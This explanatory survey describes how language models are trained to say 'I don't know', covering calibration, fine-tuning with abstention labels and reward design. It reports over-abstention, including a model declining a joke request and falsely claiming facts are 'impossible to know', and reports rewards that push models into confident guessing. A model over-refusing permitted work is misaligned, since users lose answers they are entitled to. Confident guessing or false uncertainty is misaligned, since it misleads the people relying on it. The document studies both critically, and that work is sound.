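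The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 4, 2 and −1, and three unanswerable ones have margins of 3, −2 and −3. Pairing each answerable question with each unanswerable one gives nine pairs. The answerable question has the higher margin in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The model would still answer one of the unanswerable questions and abstain on one of the answerable ones.

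The real results closely resemble this example. Across ten instruction-tuned models and three datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913, with a mean of 0.811. On average, 27 percent of unanswerable questions had a margin that favored answering, ranging from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent in the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the 27 percent as a failure to act on a signal the models carry. But the models also leaned toward abstaining on 32 percent of the answerable questions. Making them abstain more readily would reduce the first error and increase the second, so much of the problem is that the margin doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of question.

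The model's internal state contains more information than the margin captures. Nguyen and colleagues identified a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the network, that most affect the margin. A small classifier that read these components sorted 81 percent of questions correctly, compared with 69 percent for the sign of the margin.

According to the researchers, components that promote answering act in earlier layers, and components that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Even when the researchers amplified the abstaining components a thousandfold, models still answered some unanswerable questions. But removing the components that supposedly promote answering made models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, which complicates this account. The mismatch arises partly because components were labeled by whether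 they contribute more on answerable or unanswerable questions, not by whether they always push toward an answer.

The study provides little evidence about cases like Jago Pere's birthday. One dataset has questions with no definite answer, and the other two have passages that leave out information needed to answer the question. A model can often recognize these questions as unanswerable from the prompt, which it can't do with a question about a stranger's birthday. Nguyen and colleagues state that they didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions.

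All ten models had also been post-trained, so we can't tell from them what pretraining alone produced. Their developers may have directly trained them to recognize unanswerable questions. Measuring the margin in the matching base models would help settle this, although base models abstain so rarely that the margin might favor answering on almost every question.

### Calibration before and after post-training

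Researchers can also detect a base model's uncertainty from its answers alone. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question many times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was right.

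The tests covered models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

In their explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument of Kalai and colleagues that pretraining corrects simple kinds of miscalibration. To correct its confidence in the meaning of an answer, the model must be able to tell from the first token how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is feasible for a short answer, but much harder when the answer depends on a calculation the model hasn't done yet. They fully prove only one step of this argument, but the experiments agree with its predictions.

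To recognize that it lacks an answer, a model needs to anticipate its own answers, which is different from being able to describe them. Song and colleagues found that what models say about their expectations doesn't track their own probabilities in particular, and a calibrated model could fail that test. Someone who asks a calibrated base model for Jago Pere's birthday 100 times will get dates scattered across the calendar and can conclude that the model doesn't know, but someone who asks once will get a single date with no warning.

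Reinforcement learning can remove the signs of uncertainty that appear when a model is sampled repeatedly. Suppose a model is choosing between two dates, one with a 60 percent chance of being right and the other with a 40 percent chance. If it names the first date 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent of the time, it will be correct $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52 percent, of the time. If it always names the first date, it will be correct 60 percent of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes it to name the first date every time, and repeated sampling will then suggest complete confidence in an answer that has a 40 percent chance of being wrong.

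*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards harms calibration, and that calibration improves if the reward also depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is.

### Was a sentence in the training data?

If a model could tell which sentences it had trained on, it would have a good basis for abstaining. It could check the 365 possible sentences giving Mia Holdner's birthday, one for each date, and find that only the one with April 1 had appeared in its training text. For Jago Pere, it would find that no such sentence had appeared, and could write "I don't know".

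Membership inference methods detect from the outside whether a text was in a model's training data. They rely on the fact that a model tends to give a higher probability to text it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, in which an investigator trains imitation models with and without a certain record, compares their outputs, and judges which group the real model resembles more.

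This works less well on large language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* explains that larger models train on more data with fewer passes through it, so each text leaves a weaker trace. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that results overlap between texts inside and outside the training data. This is to be expected, since probability also depends on how predictable a text is.

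Newer methods get around this by testing a whole dataset at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that training on a text raises its score by a twentieth of the normal variation between texts. Comparing the scores of one training text and one other text would then identify the training text only about 51 percent of the time. But the average score of 10,000 texts varies only a hundredth as much as a single score, so the increase would be five times that variation and easy to detect. This can help show whether a developer trained on a certain collection of books, but it doesn't help with Mia Holdner's birthday, which depends on one obituary.

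### Familiar verbs and familiar names

Familiarity seems to have opposite effects in grammar and in questions about facts. Under entrenchment, familiarity with "laugh" makes learners less likely to accept "laughed the baby". In Haiku, familiarity with a name makes the model less likely to abstain, even if it lacks the particular detail. This comparison isn't in any of these papers, and the evidence for it is mixed.

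A learner that applied entrenchment to facts instead of verbs would do the reverse of what Haiku does. If writers state a person's birthday in one of every 200 mentions, a corpus that mentions someone 2,000 times should state it about ten times, and the chance that it never does is less than 1 in 20,000. A learner that found no statement would have good reason to think the birthday is secret or unknown, and should be especially willing to abstain.

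Familiarity is a reasonable shortcut because texts about famous people usually include the basic facts. In Brzezinka's study, the largest Bielik model answered correctly 6 percent of the time for the least-viewed tenth of names and 68 percent for the most-viewed. The shortcut fails when the name is familiar but the detail is missing, as in Haiku's mistake about Karpathy. That mistake doesn't exactly match entrenchment, which is about what a learner never encountered, because Karpathy's papers were probably in the training text and Haiku failed to recall them.

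Word order may partly explain such mistakes. A language model reads from left to right, so in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", it computes its internal numbers for the title before it reaches "directed". A feature at the title can therefore reflect how well the model knows the movie in general, but not whether it knows the director. In "Who directed 12 Angry Men?", the model reads "directed" before the title, so a more specific signal is possible. Ferrando and colleagues also chose their features by comparing names the model knew several facts about with names it knew nothing about, which did not require the features to distinguish one detail from another.

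Other results suggest that the contrast doesn't hold for every model. Che and Li found that the known-name feature has little effect at normal strength. Kazei's Qwen model didn't abstain on any older question, however obscure, so unfamiliarity alone can't have triggered its abstentions. The contrast fits Haiku and Gemma-4-12B best. Gemma-4-12B abstained on seven of the 42 well-known athletes Brzezinka asked it about, mostly those with lower familiarity scores.

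A direct test would need a model with a searchable training corpus. Researchers could pick famous and obscure people, confirm that a certain detail about each person never appears in the corpus, and ask the model for it. The model should invent more answers about the famous people if familiarity suppresses abstention, and fewer if the model uses absence as evidence, as entrenchment would suggest. None of these studies ran such a test.

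## What does fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" teach?

If a model already has some internal sign that it lacks an answer, a modest number of examples might teach it to act on that sign. A developer can write "I don't know" as the reply to some questions and fine-tune the model on these examples. Choosing the questions is hard because the choice depends on the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot, and the person writing the replies can't see where that line is.

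### One hundred questions

Suppose an annotator replies to 100 questions from memory, writing "I don't know" whenever they don't know the answer. The annotator knows 60 of the answers, and the model knows 50, including 40 that the annotator also knows.

| | Model knows | Model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator gives the answer | 40 | 20 |
| Annotator writes "I don't know" | 10 | 30 |

Seventy of the replies match what the model knows. Another 20 train it to state facts it doesn't know, and 10 train it to say it doesn't know facts that it does know. Those 10 teach over-abstention, which means declining questions the model could have answered correctly.

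A more knowledgeable annotator doesn't solve the problem. An annotator who looks up every answer never writes "I don't know", so the training data contains 50 facts the model hasn't learned and no abstentions.

John Schulman (2023), in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that supervised learning isn't enough to prevent hallucination and that reinforcement learning can help. Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained the argument at more length in a note that month, crediting Schulman. Training a model on an answer it knows strengthens its habit of using its knowledge. When the model doesn't know the answer, it may only memorize it, which does little harm. But fine-tuning is meant to generalize, and a model that generalizes from such examples learns to make up plausible answers. If a developer instead labeled every question on a topic, such as people, "I don't know", the model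 would learn to avoid that topic even when it knew the answers.

The same mismatch arises when developers fine-tune one model on another's replies, as many did in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT. The imitator learns to make up an answer when only the original model knows it, and to say "I don't know" when only the imitator does. Models tend to make the same errors, as *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) notes from earlier work, so the damage is smaller than it would be if the two models' knowledge were unrelated.

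Developers can find out a good deal about what a model knows by asking it questions. Yoav Goldberg therefore goes too far when he concludes that they must use reinforcement learning because they don't know what the model knows.

### Grading the model first

The usual remedy has four steps:

1. Take questions with known answers and have the model answer each one, once or several times.
2. Compare its answers with the correct ones.
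3. Keep the correct answer as the training reply where the model did well enough, and write "I don't know" where it didn't.
4. Fine-tune the model on these replies.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) applied an early version of this to models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each question once and compared the output with the correct answer.

In the main version, every training example keeps the correct answer, followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. This only partly fixes the mismatch. The 20 facts in the example above would still be in the training text, so the model would still learn to state them and then add a warning, which is closer to hedging than to abstaining.

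In another version, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty. They tested this version on factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and on four-choice exam questions. Their figures work out to these percentages of all questions:

| Questions and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
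| Factual, 7 billion parameters | 37.9 | 6.2 | 55.9 | 63.7 |
| Factual, 13 billion | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| Exam, 7 billion | 4.4 | 5.1 | 90.4 | 33.3 |
| Exam, 13 billion | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 | 43.0 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize accuracy on the questions a model answered. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 86 percent on this measure for factual questions, compared with 64 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. Wrong answers fell from about 36 percent of all questions to 6 percent, but right answers also fell, from 64 percent to 38 percent. Much of the gain therefore came with over-abstention, meaning that the model declined questions it could have answered correctly.

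The wording of the label matters too. Zhang and colleagues used 16 expressions, including "There is much debate", "There is no public information available" and "It is impossible to know". When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, one of their models answered that it was impossible to know, although he died in Paris. "I don't know" would have been true, but the model had learned to claim falsely that nobody could know. It would also be false to say that there is no public information about Mia Holdner's birthday, because one obituary made it public.

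### How many right answers count as knowing?

A model may answer a question correctly on some attempts and not on others, so whether the question is labeled "known" depends on how many times the developer asks it and how many right answers they require. The table shows how often a question would be labeled "known" under three possible rules.

| Chance that one sampled answer is right | Right on 1 try | At least 1 right in 10 | At least 5 right in 10 |
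|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | Almost never |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost always | Over 99.9% |

Asking the model each question only once gives noisy labels, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model in *R-Tuning* got 26.8 percent of the exam questions right before fine-tuning. Random guessing would have got 25 percent, so most of its correct answers were probably lucky, and the model had little real knowledge to label. This may be why it later abstained on 90 percent of the exam questions.

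*REIN* (2026) counts a question as known if at least one sampled answer is right, and notes that the result depends on the current model, the number of samples and the sampling settings. With ten samples, a model that guesses would pass this test on 99.9 percent of yes-or-no questions but only 2.7 percent of questions about birthdays. A single rule for all questions will therefore be much more lenient on some kinds than on others.

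In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) show how much the rule matters for real questions. They prompted PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in ten different ways for each question, and each time recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples. The most likely answer was right every time for 24 percent of the questions and some of the time for another 23 percent. For a further 17 percent, only random samples were ever right. Depending on the rule, 24, 47 or 64 percent of the answers count as known to the same model.

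Developers can also create labels without knowing the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much they varied, using the entropy

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give $u = 0$, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. They labeled the half of the questions with the highest values "unsure" and the rest "sure".

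Labeling a fixed half of the questions "unsure" is a poor way to estimate where the model's knowledge ends. If the model knows 80 of 100 answers, at least 30 of those get the label "unsure", and if it knows only 20, at least 30 questions it can't answer get the label "sure". On the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, this method still usually did slightly better than grading, but that measure depends only on how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A misplaced cutoff doesn't lower the score, though it matters a great deal to someone using the model.

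*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) based its labels on the probabilities a model gave to its own answers. In six open models with up to eight billion parameters, these labels led to abstention about as good as labels based on correct answers did. But this approach can't identify facts the model is confidently wrong about. If a model always wrongly gives August 21 as Mia Holdner's birthday, only someone who knows the correct date can tell that "I don't know" would be a better reply.

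### What unfamiliar facts do to a model

In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested the other half of the mismatch, where the training reply states a fact the model doesn't know. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Every reply gave the correct answer rather than "I don't know". They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on each set for up to 50 passes and tested it on other questions.

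The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It usually performed best after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6 percent. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, it should score about 36.4 percent, so learning new facts makes it worse at answering other questions.

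The damage extended to facts the model had previously got right every time. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6 percent of questions about these facts correctly when training stopped early, but 55.8 percent after 50 passes. A model trained for as long on facts it already knew well scored 98.4 percent.

This supports the warning that training on unfamiliar answers does harm, but not necessarily for the reason Yoav Goldberg gave. The tests counted wrong answers as a sign of hallucination, and the model was never trained to abstain, so it can't have got worse by becoming more willing to answer. It may have learned to ignore what it knew, or the new facts may have interfered with its memory of old ones. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from the same year that favors the second explanation and reduces forgetting by limiting how much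 training can change the model's stored facts.

Training only on the best-known facts wasn't ideal either. With early stopping, the model scored 40.5 percent after training on facts it always got right and 43.6 percent after training on facts it got right only sometimes. Training on facts the model recalls unreliably seems to help it recall other such facts, so a developer who excludes every uncertain case loses useful training examples.

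### Why the labels go stale

A label shows whether the model could answer a question before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change that. The 7-billion-parameter model in *R-Tuning* got 37.8 percent of the factual questions right before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 63.7 percent, perhaps by teaching the model the expected form of an answer and which guesses tend to be right. Labels based on the original model therefore marked as unknown many questions that a fine-tuned model could have answered.

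A label of "known" can also become wrong during training. Gekhman and colleagues' model forgot many facts that it had reliably known, so for those facts, a "known" label assigned before training would no longer have been accurate after 50 passes. And if the training text keeps the correct answer next to "I am unsure", a model trained on it often enough will learn the answer but also learn to say it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass, which limits this problem.

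When the base model is replaced with a new version, any of the labels may be wrong. Suppose a developer correctly labels the question about Mia Holdner's birthday "I don't know", and the next model is pretrained on a corpus that includes three more articles giving the date. Reusing the old examples would then teach the new model to abstain too often. Sampling and grading the model again during training, as *REIN* does, can keep the labels closer to its current knowledge.

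### Rewriting the answers to fit the model

Most fine-tuning replies contain more than one fact. A model may be able to recall every claim in a reply about dark matter except one, so neither the whole reply nor "I don't know" is the right target. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of adjusting such replies to match a model's knowledge. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model, and 3,468 conversation openings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of dialogues written by volunteers.

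Their most successful method, Recall Rewrite, used a stronger model to split each reply into claims and write five questions about each claim that required knowledge. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and no more than two produced an answer contradicting it. The stronger model then rewrote the reply without the unknown claims. If too little was left, it wrote "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information" instead. The rewriting kept about 79 percent of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 replies into abstentions. The process cost about $44.

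For example, the only claim removed from the dark matter reply was the true one that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. The base model had answered 27 percent all ten times, which is roughly dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each set of replies and tested it on 500 varied topics, about half of which had no Wikipedia page, and on requests for biographies of 500 people. An automated fact-checker compared the claims in each answer with evidence from the web or Wikipedia.

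| Training replies | Supported claims, varied topics | Supported claims, biographies | Abstentions on 500 biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 |
| Base model's own replies | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 |
| Base model's own replies, fact-checked | 80.1% | 42.3% | 6 |
| Originals without low-probability claims | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 |

Fine-tuning on the base model's own replies didn't help, though it seems a natural way to stay within the model's knowledge, because those replies include claims the model made up. Removing the unsupported claims made the replies more useful for training.

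Recall Rewrite made the model more accurate and much less informative. The number of supported claims in the biographies fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues report that a combined score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but every abstention counts as a perfect answer in that score. The model abstained on 252 of 500 people, so about 50 of the 76 points come from abstaining.

Most of those abstentions were well placed. The model trained on the original replies had answered 248 of the same 252 requests. In 224 of those answers, fewer than 40 percent of the claims were true, and only one answer was mostly correct. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who won a television contest. The abstentions on the varied topics were less well placed. Eight of the 55 were on subjects that the other model had described mostly correctly, including the drug Lovenox, where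 all 21 of its claims were right.

Recall Rewrite made the model much more willing to abstain but only slightly better at picking out unanswerable questions. In one test, half the questions had an invented concept in place of a real noun. The model trained on the original replies declined 51 percent of these and about 24 percent of the normal questions. The model trained with Recall Rewrite declined 79 percent and about 47 percent. The figures for normal questions are calculated from the published scores. Overall accuracy at deciding when to answer rose from 63.3 to 65.9 percent.

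How often a model abstains also depends on how many abstentions its training data contains. With 100 abstention examples instead of 302, and the same rule for filtering claims, Becker and colleagues' model abstained on 66 biographies instead of 252. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect when teaching new facts to a model with eight billion parameters. Raising the share of abstention data from 10 to 50 percent increased abstention by nearly 53 percent and reduced accuracy by 6.2 percent. As in pretraining, a model that can't tell which questions call for abstention learns to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in its training replies.

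### Labels for individual tokens

A developer can also adjust training for individual tokens. In "Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1", only the date requires knowing her birthday, so the developer has no reason to discourage the model from learning the rest of the sentence.

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a special rejection token during fine-tuning, much like the IDK token that Cohen and colleagues used in continued pretraining. According to *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), the model learns to give this token some probability wherever the next token in the training reply is unreliable, and can then use that probability when it generates an answer. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) instead uses labels that mark factually risky sentences, and changes the training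 only at tokens on which a fact depends.

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, showed models which individual tokens were wrong. They took summaries containing deliberate errors, such as "October" where the document had "November", and trained models to classify each token as correct or corrupted instead of predicting the next token. They then removed the classifier but kept the changes to the model's weights. On 11 other summarization datasets, the resulting models were on average more faithful to the documents than models trained with the alternatives the researchers tested.

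Both kinds of token were necessary, since training only on correct ones gave noticeably worse results. Randomly assigned labels clearly harmed a Llama and a Gemma model, but a Qwen model trained on them still improved over its starting point, so part of that model's gain didn't come from the information in the labels.

This method doesn't teach abstention. It avoids the mismatch between annotator and model because the document shows whether "October" is right, regardless of what the model remembers. When someone asks the model for a birthday from memory, there is no document to check the answer against.

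### A signal or a type of question?

Fine-tuning could teach abstention by connecting "I don't know" to an internal signal the model already has. Or the model could learn which kinds of questions had that reply in the training set. Kazei's Qwen model, for example, seemed to have learned to abstain when a question looked recent. A model that had learned only the question types couldn't tell the cases of Mia Holdner and Jago Pere apart, because questions about their birthdays look the same.

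The training questions often contain clues to whether the model can answer them. Zhang and colleagues measured the questions' perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. The exam questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had got wrong had a perplexity of 116, compared with 22 for the ones it had got right. A model might therefore learn to be unsure whenever a question is worded in an unusual way. But a high perplexity can also mean that the subject is unfamiliar, so this result doesn't show whether the model is responding to the wording or to its own lack of knowledge.

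Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 the factual questions. Its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model got wrong, so the labels partly reflect how hard the questions are for models in general. A model that learned to recognize hard questions would abstain fairly sensibly, but it would make mistakes where its own knowledge differed from that of other models.

The biographies provide better evidence for an internal signal. The requests were identical except for the name, yet the model trained with Recall Rewrite abstained mostly on people the comparison model described wrongly. Recall Rewrite training included only 302 abstentions, which seems too few for the model to learn from scratch which names are obscure. It could still have relied partly on how unusual a name looks.

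The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Becker and colleagues. They kept the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions, and changed only which claims appeared in the answers.

| Share of known claims in the answers | Abstentions on 500 biographies | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The abstention examples had almost no effect on biographies unless the other training replies stayed within what the model knew. If the model had only learned which prompts call for abstention, all three versions should have abstained about equally often. The result makes sense if the model learns to use a signal of unfamiliarity. That signal helps predict whether a training reply will be an answer or an abstention when the answers contain only familiar facts, but it is much less useful when they are full of unfamiliar ones.

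The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the average answer shrank from 16.5 claims to 12.6 as the share of known claims fell. Training on unfamiliar claims may also have encouraged guessing more than the abstention examples could counteract. Yoav Goldberg predicted this effect, and it could happen whether or not the model had an internal signal.

The model also learned to abstain on some types of request by mistake. The rewriting process had sometimes replaced a good reply with an abstention, as with "Tell me a funny joke!" and a simple logic puzzle about pizza. On a test of following instructions, the model declined 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. When asked for a short joke about someone who works at the IRS, it replied that it had insufficient information. A lack of information can't explain that reply, so Becker and colleagues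 recommend removing such abstentions from the training data.

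## What do rewards and penalties add?

Reinforcement learning provides direct negative evidence whenever a grader gives one of the model's answers a low score. Adam, Eve and Sarah got this kind of evidence when they misstated a fact. Fine-tuning gives the model replies to imitate but never marks its own replies wrong. Pretraining text can't do so either, because its writers had never seen the model's guesses. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem about labeled examples gives an abstract reason to expect negative evidence to help.

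A score is less informative than a correction, though. Suppose a model answers that Jago Pere's birthday is August 21, and the grader returns a penalty. Training lowers the probability of August 21 and raises the probability of other answers, mostly those that were already likely. Here, those are the 364 other dates, so penalties alone could move the model from one guess to the next. The model will learn to abstain only if it sometimes tries abstaining and abstaining scores better than guessing.

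### When does a guess pay?

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for an error. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The table applies the rule to two birthdays. The model has narrowed the first down to two dates, one of which has a 60 percent chance of being right. The second is Jago Pere's, for which any date has a 1/365 chance of being right.

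| Penalty $L$ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score at 60% | Average score for Jago Pere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a 75 percent confidence threshold. Their formula, $t/(1-t)$ for a threshold $t$, gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67 percent.

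Teachers have long used the same rule. Older versions of the SAT subtracted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, which puts the threshold at 20 percent, the chance that a blind guess is right. A grader can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns $t$ and an error earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $p$ exceeds $t$.

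### Comparing several attempts

Many recent studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question. Each answer's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive credit more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of the three birthdays and abstains once each time. With 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the credits are:

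| Question | Attempts | Credit if right | Credit if wrong | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 7 right, 1 abstention | 0.38 | – | −2.65 |
| Mia Holdner | 2 right, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | 1.60 | −0.73 | 0.44 |
| Jago Pere | 7 wrong, 1 abstention | – | −0.38 | 2.65 |

Abstaining always scores 0, but the credit it receives depends on how the model's other attempts turned out. Training therefore discourages abstention on questions about Einstein and encourages it on questions about Jago Pere, without anyone having to work out beforehand what the model knows.

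Now suppose the grader gives −1 to abstentions as well as errors. All eight attempts at Jago Pere's birthday then score the same, so training on that question changes nothing. On the other two questions, the abstention scores below the average. Since abstaining never scores above the average and often scores below it, training should make it disappear.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared these two reward schemes. They describe any group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, but as the Holdner example shows, this is true only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with another language model as the grader. For Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory, the results were:

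| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement, −1 for errors and abstentions | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement, −1 for errors, 0 for abstentions | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Scoring abstentions separately from errors cut wrong answers by almost two-thirds and lowered right answers by only 1.4 percentage points compared with the untrained model. Fine-tuning with abstention labels lowered right answers by 14 points and removed far fewer errors. Qwen2.5 7B had a larger drop in right answers, from 30.6 to 24.9 percent, while its wrong answers fell from 48.1 to 8.7 percent.

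Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving the model retrieved documents. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the model abstained on 15, 24 and 34 percent of questions and got 27, 19 and 16 percent wrong. They conclude that 0 is best, but they judge the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score equals the average reward when abstaining earns 0, so the model trained on that reward had an advantage.

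Much of the benefit seems to come from grading the model's current answers. When Wei and colleagues rewarded abstention on questions that the original model had failed 256 times in a row, the score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to outdated labels, since the set of questions the model can answer changes during training. Training on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers left 43.7 percent of answers wrong, compared with 19.4 percent when the program kept sampling and grading new ones.

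### Rewarding only correct answers

Developers who train models to reason usually reward only correct answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects abstention by training four models on math competition problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8 percent afterward.

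They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. One of these problems describes a set of consecutive integers on a blackboard with one number missing, but no longer states where the set begins. A model trained only on ordinary problems assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture abstained. Training on the mixture raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the unanswerable word problems to 85 percent, while its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 90 to 85 percent. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of the training set.

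Under this reward, a model learns to recognize faulty questions more than to admit ignorance. On an answerable problem, abstaining and answering wrongly both earn 0. To maximize its reward, the model should therefore abstain only when the chance that the question is unanswerable is greater than the chance that its best answer is right. A question about Jago Pere's birthday has an answer, so the model should guess even if it doesn't know the date.

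### Why rarity still matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model produces. If a model abstains with a probability of 0.0001 per attempt, the chance that 16 attempts include an abstention is

$$1 - 0.9999^{16} \approx 0.0016$$

or about 0.16 percent. Only one group in 625 then contains an abstention, and in the other 624 the reward for abstaining has no effect, however large it is. The scarcity of abstentions in pretraining text can therefore still hold a model back long after pretraining ends.

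The gradients show the same thing. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the average change in a reply's score is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the reply's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. For a reply with a probability of 0.0001 that earns 1 more than average, this is 0.0001. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on that reply, the corresponding figure is $1 - p_i$, or 0.9999, nearly ten thousand times as large. Fine-tuning is a much faster way to make a rare reply common, even though it is a worse way to learn when to use it.

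*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model. On open-ended math problems, the model abstained 0.03 percent of the time, despite a prompt to answer only if certain. At that rate, with eight attempts sampled per question, only about 19 of the roughly 8,000 training questions would produce an abstention in one pass. After reinforcement learning, the model never abstained.

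The same model abstained more often on medical exam questions that listed "I Don't Know" as a fifth option, choosing it 6.6 percent of the time before training. If those abstentions were spread evenly, about 42 percent of groups would contain at least one. Reinforcement learning could then raise or lower the rate, depending on the reward. A prompt can be enough to get a model to start abstaining, but it wasn't for the math problems.

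Jha and colleagues next fine-tuned the model to abstain before reinforcement learning. In one version they replaced a random 30 percent of the correct answers with "I don't know", and in the other they did so for the questions the model had got wrong. These are the results on math:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random abstentions first | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
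| Abstentions on failed questions first | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

Fine-tuning solved the sampling problem but seems to have damaged the model. When the model answered, it was right 57 percent of the time in the random version and 39 percent in the other, compared with 66 percent after reinforcement learning alone. If it had learned where its knowledge ends, those percentages should have risen. Jha and colleagues suspect that the 39 percent version did worse because about 60 percent of its replies after fine-tuning were abstentions. They also rewarded abstaining less in the two fine-tuned versions than in the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

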